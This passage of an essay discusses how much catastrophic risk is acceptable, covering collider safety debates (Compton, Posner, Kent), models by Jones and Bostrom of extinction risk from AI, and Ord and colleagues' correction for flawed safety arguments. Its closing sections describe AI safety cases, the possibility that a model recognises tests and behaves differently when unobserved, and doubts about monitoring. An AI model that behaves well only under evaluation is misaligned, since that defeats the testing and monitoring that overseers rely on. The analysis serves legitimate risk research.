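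It is less certain whether Compton named the limit. Bethe gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, answering Kent through a colleague, he suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and he called it "far, far too large".

Kent inferred that Compton did say it, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look reckless. AI Impacts adds that Compton lived for three more years and was still lecturing in the month before he died. Silence is weak evidence, though, and Kent called the inference natural but perhaps incorrect in the first version of his paper. Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind, which seems inconsistent with being willing to run a three-in-a-million chance.

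If the report is accurate, Compton would have accepted a risk from one test three billion times as high as Kent would allow in a year. He was also speaking of the actual risk, not a bound on it. But he was deciding during a world war, with the possibility of a German bomb in mind, and HSE acknowledges that people may tolerate different risks in war than in peace.

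## Whether large benefits justify a larger risk

Kent derived his limit from the number of deaths that society tolerates, and what anyone might gain from RHIC hardly entered the calculation. A cost-benefit analysis weighs the gain against the risk. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's post on the LHC gives the simplest version. Suppose an experiment has a probability *P* of destroying humanity and otherwise makes each of *N* lives *X* times better. Doing nothing is worth *N*, and going ahead is worth (1 − *P*) × *N* × *X* on average. The experiment therefore pays if

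*X* > 1/(1 − *P*)

Lives need to improve by only about one part in a billion to justify a one in a billion risk. The post suggests that spin-offs from physics, such as medical imaging and the World Wide Web, have probably improved lives by more than that.

The same rule allows far larger gambles. One commenter noted that it would permit a 50% chance of destroying everything good in return for a 50% chance of slightly more than doubling it, and concluded that the rule must be wrong.

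### Posner's analysis of RHIC

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge known for applying economics to law, tried to put real numbers into such a calculation in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, sets out the steps:

1. Extinction would cost $600 trillion. Posner counted six billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000.
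2. He put the probability of a strangelet disaster at 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in ten million. That makes the expected loss $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years when discounted at 3% a year.
3. He assumed that RHIC would bring benefits of $250 million a year. Over ten years, discounted in the same way, these exceed the collider's cost of $1.7 billion by about $400 million.
4. Subtracting the expected loss leaves minus $100 million, so RHIC was not worth running.

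The result depends almost entirely on the second step. With everything else unchanged, other probabilities give these results:

| Assumed yearly probability | Expected loss over ten years | Net value of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | $5 billion | −$4.7 billion |
| 10⁻⁷ (Posner) | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | $50 million | +$350 million |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ (supernova bound) | $10 million | +$390 million |
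| 2 × 10⁻¹² (strongest lunar bound) | $10,000 | +$400 million |

RHIC breaks even at an annual risk of catastrophe of about 8 × 10⁻⁸, just below the figure Posner chose. Dividing his figure by ten turns a small loss into a clear gain, while multiplying it by ten makes the loss almost fifty times larger.

Posner's estimate of 10⁻⁷ is a number he picked between the upper bounds that two teams of physicists had published, and nobody had estimated the probability at that value. (Parson objects that the Brookhaven team later raised its middle bound to one in 500,000 a year, but that figure is its bound for all ten years.) In *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, the physicist Kapusta (2008) contrasts a lottery, which somebody is sure to win eventually, with RHIC, where a disaster need never happen. If the theoretical case against strangelets is right, the expected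 loss is close to zero and only the benefits and the construction cost matter.

Posner's value for a life is also strange. He usually used a few million dollars, in line with what people in rich countries pay to avoid small risks, but he cut this about a hundredfold for probabilities below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such risks. Parson found none of the reasons persuasive. People will already pay less to avoid a smaller risk, so reducing the value of each life as well discounts for low probability twice. As a result, the $3 quadrillion cost Posner gave for a two-kilometre asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people is five times his figure for killing everyone. At the $2 million a life he used for that asteroid, RHIC would break even at an annual risk of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is the supernova bound.

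Estimates of the benefits are no more certain. Posner later suggested that the benefits might be near zero, and even if they were $200 million a year, a perfectly safe collider would barely cover its costs. Parson concluded that such flexible figures could not settle the matter, and that people would really be choosing between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge. That seems right for RHIC, though the exercise shows how small the probability of catastrophe had to be for the benefits to outweigh the risk.

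### Kent's reply

Kent partly agreed with the complaint that he had ignored benefits. Basic research has some chance of leading to a discovery that saves an enormous number of lives, and that chance need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. If RHIC had a one in a billion chance of eventually saving six billion lives, that would offset a one in a billion chance of killing six billion people. The research might also lead to unforeseen harm, so the argument works only for people who expect scientific progress to do more good than harm overall.

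He had two reservations. The first is that his test of 120 certain deaths already takes the benefits into account, because people who would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 bystanders know they would be giving up its discoveries.

The second is that a favourable balance justifies a risk without making it negligible. Someone who calls a risk negligible has to defend only the probability, but someone who calls it justified must also show that the benefits are real and explain why other people should bear the risk. RHIC's defenders had argued only that the risk was negligible.

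### Jones's model of growth and extinction

People who want to build advanced AI claim much larger benefits than any collider could offer, including rapid economic growth, cures for most diseases and protection from other catastrophes. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk such gains could be worth. He supposes that running advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year but carries a fixed yearly risk of killing everyone.

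To compare the risk of extinction with the gain in consumption, he measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth running. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, so people should switch the AI off immediately.

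At a yearly risk of 1%, how long they should keep going depends on how much good extra wealth does them. Jones uses a standard utility function:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1

Here *c* is consumption, and *ū* is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead, which is assigned a well-being of zero. γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, well-being can never exceed *ū*, no matter how much people consume.

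As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth. They should stop taking the risk when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction then equals the gain from 10% growth. If γ is 1, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%.

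In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk on the day it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the highest one-off probability of extinction worth accepting.

| What AI brings if it succeeds | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
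| 10% growth, and lives of 200 years | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption, and lives of 200 years | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies little risk, because even infinite consumption can't raise well-being above a ceiling. But longer life directly offsets the risk of death, so doubling lifespans raises the acceptable risk to more than 25%.

Jones says the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are made up, and offers the model as a way to see which assumptions matter. Even the smallest figure in the table, 1.9%, is about 19 trillion times the risk Kent would allow from a collider in a year.

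The benefits explain only part of this gap. Population size cancels out of Jones's equations because everyone shares both the danger and the gain. His model tests individual risk, meaning whether the bet is good for a typical person. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that this view could lead to lower limits on risk.

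### Bostrom's surgery analogy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who earlier helped make extinction risk an academic subject, reached even higher figures by focusing on longer lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without it, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes.

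His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and they live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

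Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. So he also models people who value each extra year a little less than the one before, with a level of caution taken from health economics. This change alone lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. Such a person would refuse the coin flip but accept the same bet at a 39% chance of death, so the model may still understate how cautious people are.

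### What a delay costs

These calculations compare acting now with never acting, but often the alternative is to wait and get the same benefits at a lower risk. Another commenter on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's post made this point about the LHC, arguing that CERN could take "a decade or five" to study the dangers and lose almost nothing.

Posner's figures support delaying RHIC for a year to study its risk. The same physics could still have been discovered after the delay. Postponing ten years of benefits by one year would have cost about $60 million at his discount rate, plus the expense of an idle machine. If the research had lowered the probability of catastrophe from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸, it would have removed about $460 million of expected loss.

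Delaying AI could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Jones leaves safety research out of his model but accepts that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Tom Houlden added pauses and safety progress in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an online extension of Jones's paper. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in how the code searched for the best pause. In the corrected version, pausing is best under some assumptions.

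In most of the cases Bostrom models, the best delay before launching an AI system is between zero and a few years. The delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate to slow rate, because a short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves. If the risk is extremely high and never falls, the best choice in his model is never to launch. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He therefore favors developing it quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

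The length of these delays depends on how many people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. At that rate, if the risk of extinction is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are not close to death. So a short delay would mean about a third as many deaths as Bostrom assumes, and a much smaller reduction in risk would justify it.

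Bostrom warns that a pause could also backfire by pushing development into secret or military projects, or by letting computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when the pause ends. He says his models do not on their own imply any particular policy.

### Häggström's case against the gamble

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that AI companies should not take this kind of risk at all. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi held up at an opening bridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and your family. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's then-upcoming decision on whether to release GPT-5.

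Häggström names three differences between the taxi ride and AI, and thinks each calls for more caution with AI. Nobody knows the probability of an AI disaster, the stakes are far higher, and the taxi driver at least asks the passengers. The second difference is the most open to dispute, because if Bostrom is right about the benefits, people stand to gain centuries of life from AI, while the taxi passengers would save only five minutes. However, Häggström is discussing the release of a single product, and most of the benefits Bostrom describes would come from a later and much more powerful system.

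Häggström calculates that even a one in a million risk of extinction from a single AI release means 8,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. He calls that "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not treat the number as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses can lead to absurd conclusions, as in Pascal's Wager, and a risk of 10⁻³⁰ would not bother him.

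The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson would accept 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to give a figure but says his is far below the present risk, which he estimates at a double-digit percentage. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

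He also warns against applying such a number to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. For the total risk across those releases to stay at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700. Companies release models repeatedly, whereas Bostrom's surgery happens once, and each release brings only part of the promised benefit.

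### Whether future generations count

In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's formula, the number of future people matters a great deal if the benefits go mainly to people alive today, but it does not affect the result if future people share the benefits, because *N*, the number of people who will ever live, then cancels out.

Much of the case for developing AI quickly has this form. At present death rates, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay. The delay would have little effect on people born centuries from now, whereas extinction would prevent them from being born at all. Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. If each of them counts as much as someone alive today, a year's delay is worth 62 million deaths if it lowers the risk of extinction by about six in a billion.

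Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people. In a note to the forum version, he says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk but left it for future work, which he might never do. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that many existing people want humanity to continue, and that the paper leaves this out. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people concerned only with their own survival should accept a higher risk.

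Giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. When Jones gives it much more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 26.9% to 91%. Longer lives increase the number of people alive at any time in every later century, and his planner accepts a large risk to achieve that.

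This result requires births to continue at the same rate. If limited space or resources kept the population constant, longer lives would mean fewer births, and much of the gain would disappear. The result also assumes that society can't take the offer later. A planner who cared about the whole future would lose very little by waiting for the same longer lives at a lower risk.

### Whose consent is needed

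A heart patient chooses surgery only for himself, but whoever launches a superintelligence would be choosing for eight billion people with different interests. In Jones's model, poor people should accept more risk than rich people because extra consumption does more for them. Bostrom expects people who are old, ill or badly off to gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting. If one person would accept a 35% risk for rapid growth and another only 1.9%, then at any risk between those figures, the decision whether to launch will go against one of them.

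Häggström does not think individual consent, as in medicine, can solve this, because hardly any large project would go ahead if everyone on Earth could veto it. In 2025 he called instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he set the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population and criticised Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent.

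He doubts that most people would agree. He guesses that few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and Bostrom's models also rest on assumptions about what people value. A vote would at least replace such guesses, but the majority would still impose the risk on those who voted against it and on children too young to vote.

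## When the safety argument is likelier to be wrong than the accident is to happen

Whatever limit people choose, someone has to show that the risk is below it, and that person may make a mistake. Suppose a safety review puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute warn that this is the probability of catastrophe only if the reviewers' argument is sound. We would expect many of a billion equally solid-looking arguments to contain hidden flaws, so a flaw in this one may be far more likely than the accident.

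### From one in a billion to one in a million

Ord and colleagues write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". The probability of catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The bar means "given" and ¬ means "not", so P(X|¬A) is the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is unsound. The reviewers calculate only P(X|A). They miss the second product, which is the risk from argument failure. A safety argument fails when its theory, model or calculation is wrong.

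In the paper's example, the review looks very solid and has only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, a catastrophe remains unlikely, again at one in 1,000. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reviewers' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the reviewers had made a mistake.

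The formula also applies when reviewers call a catastrophe impossible. They set P(X|A) at zero, but the second product remains. Bethe relied on his understanding of the physics when he wrote that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible", and a cautious reader could still ask how likely that understanding was to be wrong.

For most risks, the correction for the chance that the safety argument is wrong is too small to bother with. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire isn't worth investigating, but an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths adds 1,000 expected deaths.

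### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually separate uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about the numbers they put into it. Ord and colleagues find this too crude because it leaves out errors in calculation and in the underlying theory. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer uses a theory of gravity to build a model from the asteroid's position, speed and mass. The model may or may not include the pull of other planets. The astronomer then calculates the probability of an impact.

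The argument is sound if all three parts are good enough, so

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct. If each part has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 99.7% chance. "Adequate" is a weaker requirement than "true". Newton's mechanics is adequate for most asteroids, although it fails completely for the electrons in an atom.

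NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because software from the contractor Lockheed Martin produced results in imperial units and NASA's software treated them as metric. Calculation errors like this become more likely when different teams in different places carry out the steps.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is the paper's main example of model failure. Designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes. Eight years earlier, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had written up their argument that a bomb could not ignite the air.

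In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the way rock conducts heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. It is more than a hundred times older. Kelvin left out radioactivity, which keeps the interior warm, because nobody had discovered it yet. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of theory. Leaving it out today would be a modelling error.

Collider safety reviews rely on theory that colliders are built to test. Calculating what the LHC would produce requires quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, which the LHC was meant to explore. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* describes this as a kind of catch-22, in which the safety assessment may need knowledge that only the experiment can provide.

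### How often arguments fail

No one has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues borrow figures from other fields:

| What researchers counted | How often they found errors |
|---|---|
| Retracted papers in MEDLINE, a biomedical database | 0.006% of papers, or an estimated 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones |
| Wrong drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% of the doses given |
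| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | About 88% |

"Probing the Improbable" uses retractions of scientific papers to estimate that a typical argument has more than a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. It uses errors in hospital drug doses to estimate that each simple calculation has about a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake. The paper argues that risk analysts are probably more careful than busy hospital staff, but not by many orders of magnitude.

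These figures are a rough guide at best. The retractions and dosing errors come from medicine, and the paper acknowledges that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. Many of the errors also would not change a conclusion. Most of the flawed statistics in the two journals, for example, came from rounding and copying. On the other hand, journals retract papers only for serious flaws that other scientists notice, so retractions undercount errors. Some errors stay hidden for years, such as a bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language, which programmers took nine years to find because it appeared only with very large lists.

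The colliders' own record is short but more relevant. In 1999, physicists ruled out black holes at any foreseeable collider, but that assurance held for only two years. CERN's 2003 study relied instead on Hawking radiation. The following year, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation cast doubt on that radiation. The first RHIC report contained a wrong collision rate, and RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom addressed the selection effect.

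Flaws were therefore common, even in work that everyone knew to be important, but none of the corrections changed a verdict from "safe" to "dangerous". The collider record suggests that an argument of this kind will probably contain some mistake. There are too few reviews to tell whether the chance of a mistake that invalidates the argument is one in ten or one in a million.

### What the formula does to the RHIC and LHC figures

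By basing the supernova bound on observations, Dar and colleagues made an error of theory less likely but lengthened the argument. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps between the cosmic rays and the bound. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake in the model or the calculation, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

If each of the argument's 30 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. This is 150,000 times the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk of catastrophe from ten years of RHIC. If only one step carried that risk of error, the chance of a mistake would still be 5,000 times the bound.

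A flaw in a safety argument does not itself cause a catastrophe, so the 0.3% chance of a flaw has to be multiplied by P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. The result exceeds the calculated bound only if P(X|¬A) is above about one in 150,000. The paper therefore concludes too quickly that argument failure would easily overshadow the calculated risk.

For the LHC there was no calculated probability to correct. Ord and colleagues instead start with a limit on expected deaths and work backwards. If the limit is *l* deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, then

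P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ *l* ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹)

With a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They thought it very bold to put the chance of the argument failing much below one in 1,000, but hypothetically allowed one in 10,000. P(X|¬A) would then have to be below 0.15%. They saw no grounds for confidence that it is, since hardly anyone has any idea what the value should be.

A limit of 1,000 deaths is also generous by the standards Kent discussed. With stricter limits, the probability of catastrophe after an argument failure has to be far lower:

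| Limit | Highest P(X\|¬A) if the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing | Highest P(X\|¬A) if it has a 1 in 10,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expected deaths | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| 10 expected deaths | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 expected death | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 10⁻¹² a year | 10⁻¹¹ a year |

The last row is a problem for Kent's proposal. A calculation alone can hardly show that an experiment meets a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, because the chance of an error in the calculation is much larger. Even with a bound on vacuum decay of 2 × 10⁻³⁶, the experiment meets the limit only if the physicists made no important mistake, or if a catastrophe would be almost impossible even if they had made one.

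Ord and colleagues concluded that the 2008 report should not be the final safety assessment of the LHC. Before CERN went ahead, they wanted experts from outside physics to help estimate the probability that the safety argument was wrong, P(¬A), and the probability of catastrophe if it was, P(X|¬A). They also wanted these experts to help choose a tolerable number of expected deaths and consider the value of future generations. They expected CERN to start the collider without this further work, and it did.

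### What remains after an argument fails

The paper gives no evidence for any particular value of P(X|¬A), yet the result depends on it as much as on the error rate. Finding a flaw in a safety argument removes a reason to think the activity is safe but usually gives no reason to think it is dangerous, so people should return to the probability they held before they heard the argument. If an astronomer published a faulty proof that a new telescope could not destroy the Earth, nobody would fear the telescope when the fault was found.

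That earlier probability may be tiny. If a catastrophe had a one in a billion chance before anyone wrote the review, P(X|¬A) is also about one in a billion, and the corrected figure in the paper's example stays at one in a billion. Physicists had reasons to think the risk from RHIC was low even without the evidence from the Moon and exploding stars. A dangerous strangelet would have to meet four conditions, each of which they considered unlikely, and an arithmetic error in the supernova bound would not make any of them more likely.

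This is a good objection to the number in the paper's example, but it does not remove the problem, because the low starting probability is also a judgment that could be wrong. Suppose a physicist is 90% confident that P(X|¬A) is one in a billion but allows a 10% chance that it is one in 1,000. The average is about one in 10,000. With a one in 1,000 chance of argument failure, the corrected risk is about 10⁻⁷, still a hundred times the reviewers' figure. The physicist would have to be about 99.9% confident in the lower value to keep the correction from more than doubling that figure.

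It also matters which part of the argument fails. A unit error in a computer program is no evidence about strangelets. A failure of theory is more worrying, because physicists use the same theory to judge that the accident is improbable. If they had misunderstood the forces between quarks as badly as Kelvin misunderstood the Earth's heat, they would have to reconsider the four conditions as well as the bounds. Errors of theory may be the rarest kind in modern physics, but they probably leave the most risk.

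Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks in general, extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. But they argue that when a probability is very small, almost any other value is higher, so doubt pushes the figure up. This argument works for estimates, but less well for the upper bounds in the collider debate, where the true probability may be far below the published number. The weakest lunar bound allowed a one in 100,000 chance of disaster over ten years of running RHIC. A physicist who privately put the risk at one in a billion would have no reason to be alarmed by a mistake in that bound.

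### When several arguments fail together

Although any argument might be flawed, Ord and colleagues hold that further arguments can strengthen a safety case if they are independent. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building the LHC's case this way, with each layer of argument partly covering for possible flaws in the one before.

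Two arguments offer less protection if they share a weakness. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake that would defeat both. The chance that both fail is then about one in 10,000, roughly a hundred times what it would be if they were independent. A third argument with the same weakness would not reduce it.

The layers of physical argument for the LHC's safety do better than this in one respect, because some of the ways one layer could fail would strengthen another. A shared error is more likely to come from the two physicists who developed all the layers in a single paper, since any blind spot of theirs could affect several at once.

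An accident at CERN shows how checks can fail together. In 2007, a design defect caused one of the LHC's magnet units to explode during a test. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built it, said that the engineers had missed "some very simple balance of forces". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* recounts that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed it too. If each review had an independent one in ten chance of missing the defect, the chance of all four missing it would be one in 10,000. In a machine with so many parts, a coincidence that rare could still happen somewhere, but it seems likelier that the reviewers shared an assumption or trusted the earlier checks.

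To make errors less likely, Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and studying the same risk with different theories and models. They also support a proposal for a blue team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a red team that tries to demonstrate a danger, with the two criticising each other over several rounds. Ord and colleagues expect such methods to cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude in many cases. Kent and Plaga acted as something like red teams for RHIC and the LHC, though neither laboratory had appointed them.

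### Would this forbid dropping a pencil?

Ord and colleagues argue that the risk left by every safety argument is not a reason to avoid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. But they say no one can describe a plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe either, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out.

They do not cancel as fully for a collider, because physicists could describe how a strangelet might consume the Earth, and leaving the machine off prevents that accident. A defender of the LHC could weigh possible life-saving discoveries against that risk, as Kent allowed, but the argument would then be about benefits as well as safety.

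The paper accepts that people can predict some probabilities below one in a million, since lotteries could not operate otherwise. But a lottery's organisers know how many combinations exist and can check their predictions against thousands of draws, while a physicist who calculates the chance that a collider will destroy the Earth has no comparable record of results.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take a reported probability at face value. In their main example, the figure becomes

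0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is a tenth of their own answer but still a hundred times the reviewers'. A critic could dismiss the correction only by being almost certain that it is mistaken. The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the paper's figure of one in a million is right if the argument holds, and that figure again depends on P(X|¬A).

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* goes further and calls a very low calculated probability of disaster "virtually meaningless", because the chance of error is so much larger. That is an overstatement, because a careful review can still lower the overall probability people should assign to disaster, though only down to the level set by the chance that the safety argument is wrong.

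### Why the correction hardly changes a 10% estimate

The formula moves every figure towards P(X|¬A), so its effect depends on the original figure. The table uses the paper's assumptions of a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is.

| Reported probability | Corrected probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | A billion times higher |
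| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | A thousand times higher |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Twice as high |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | None |
| 10% | 9.99% | Slightly lower |

Hubinger estimates the extinction risk at above 10%, which is high enough that the correction makes little difference. Correcting a 10% estimate for a one in 1,000 chance of error would leave it between 9.99% and 10.09%, whatever the value of P(X|¬A).

Forecasts about AI are much less reliable than that, and a large enough chance of error does matter. If the reasoning behind a 10% estimate is as likely to be wrong as right, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, depending on the risk if the reasoning is wrong. If that risk is 2%, the corrected estimate is 6%, and if it is 30%, the corrected estimate is 20%. Model error can move the estimate either way because the risk could be well below or well above 10%.

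However, doubt alone cannot make such an estimate small. To lower 10% to one in a million, someone would have to be at least 99.999% sure that the reasoning behind it is wrong. The formula may also not suit a figure like Hubinger's. A person who states an overall belief has probably already allowed for being mistaken, so applying the formula would count that doubt twice.

### AI safety cases that claim a low risk

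Argument failure matters much more when a developer claims that a particular model is safe. Such a claim usually comes with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is low enough. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe.

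Suppose "very low" meant one in a million, the safety case had a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk if it was flawed was one in 1,000. The corrected risk would be about one in 10,000, a hundred times the claim. These numbers are invented, but a 10% chance of a flaw is not unreasonably high for an argument about systems that researchers understand far less well than proton collisions. It is also harder to assume that P(X|¬A) is tiny for AI than for colliders, because physicists can say that strangelets probably do not exist, while advanced AI already exists and some of the people building it consider a catastrophe quite likely within years.

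The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight main claims. If the conclusion needed all eight, and each had an independent 95% chance of being right, there would be a one in three chance that at least one was wrong. One of the claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has not overlooked an important route to catastrophe. Anthropic was right to state this openly, since overlooking a route is the same kind of error as overlooking the role of lithium-7 at Castle Bravo. But as Ord and colleagues observe, no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed.

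Another claim is that severe misalignment across most situations, undetected by the company, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It rates the problem "unlikely" on two of these lines of evidence and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Combining the four ratings into "very unlikely" is reasonable if each line of evidence can be wrong without the others also being wrong.

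A model that recognises when people are testing it could behave well in the tests and differently elsewhere. This would undermine both the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones, to the extent that the experience came from similar tests. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had raised the same concern in March about an earlier safety case, for Claude Opus 4.6. The stakes are high because Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment were present.

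In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

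Jurkovic and colleagues thought that the safety argument might well fail, but that the models would probably be unable to cause a catastrophe even if it did. In the formula's terms, P(¬A) was substantial but P(X|¬A) was low. The physicists' position on strangelets was similar, but the laws of physics will not change before the next collider run, whereas each new generation of AI models is more capable than the last. A low P(X|¬A) for the models of July 2026 therefore gives little reassurance about their successors.

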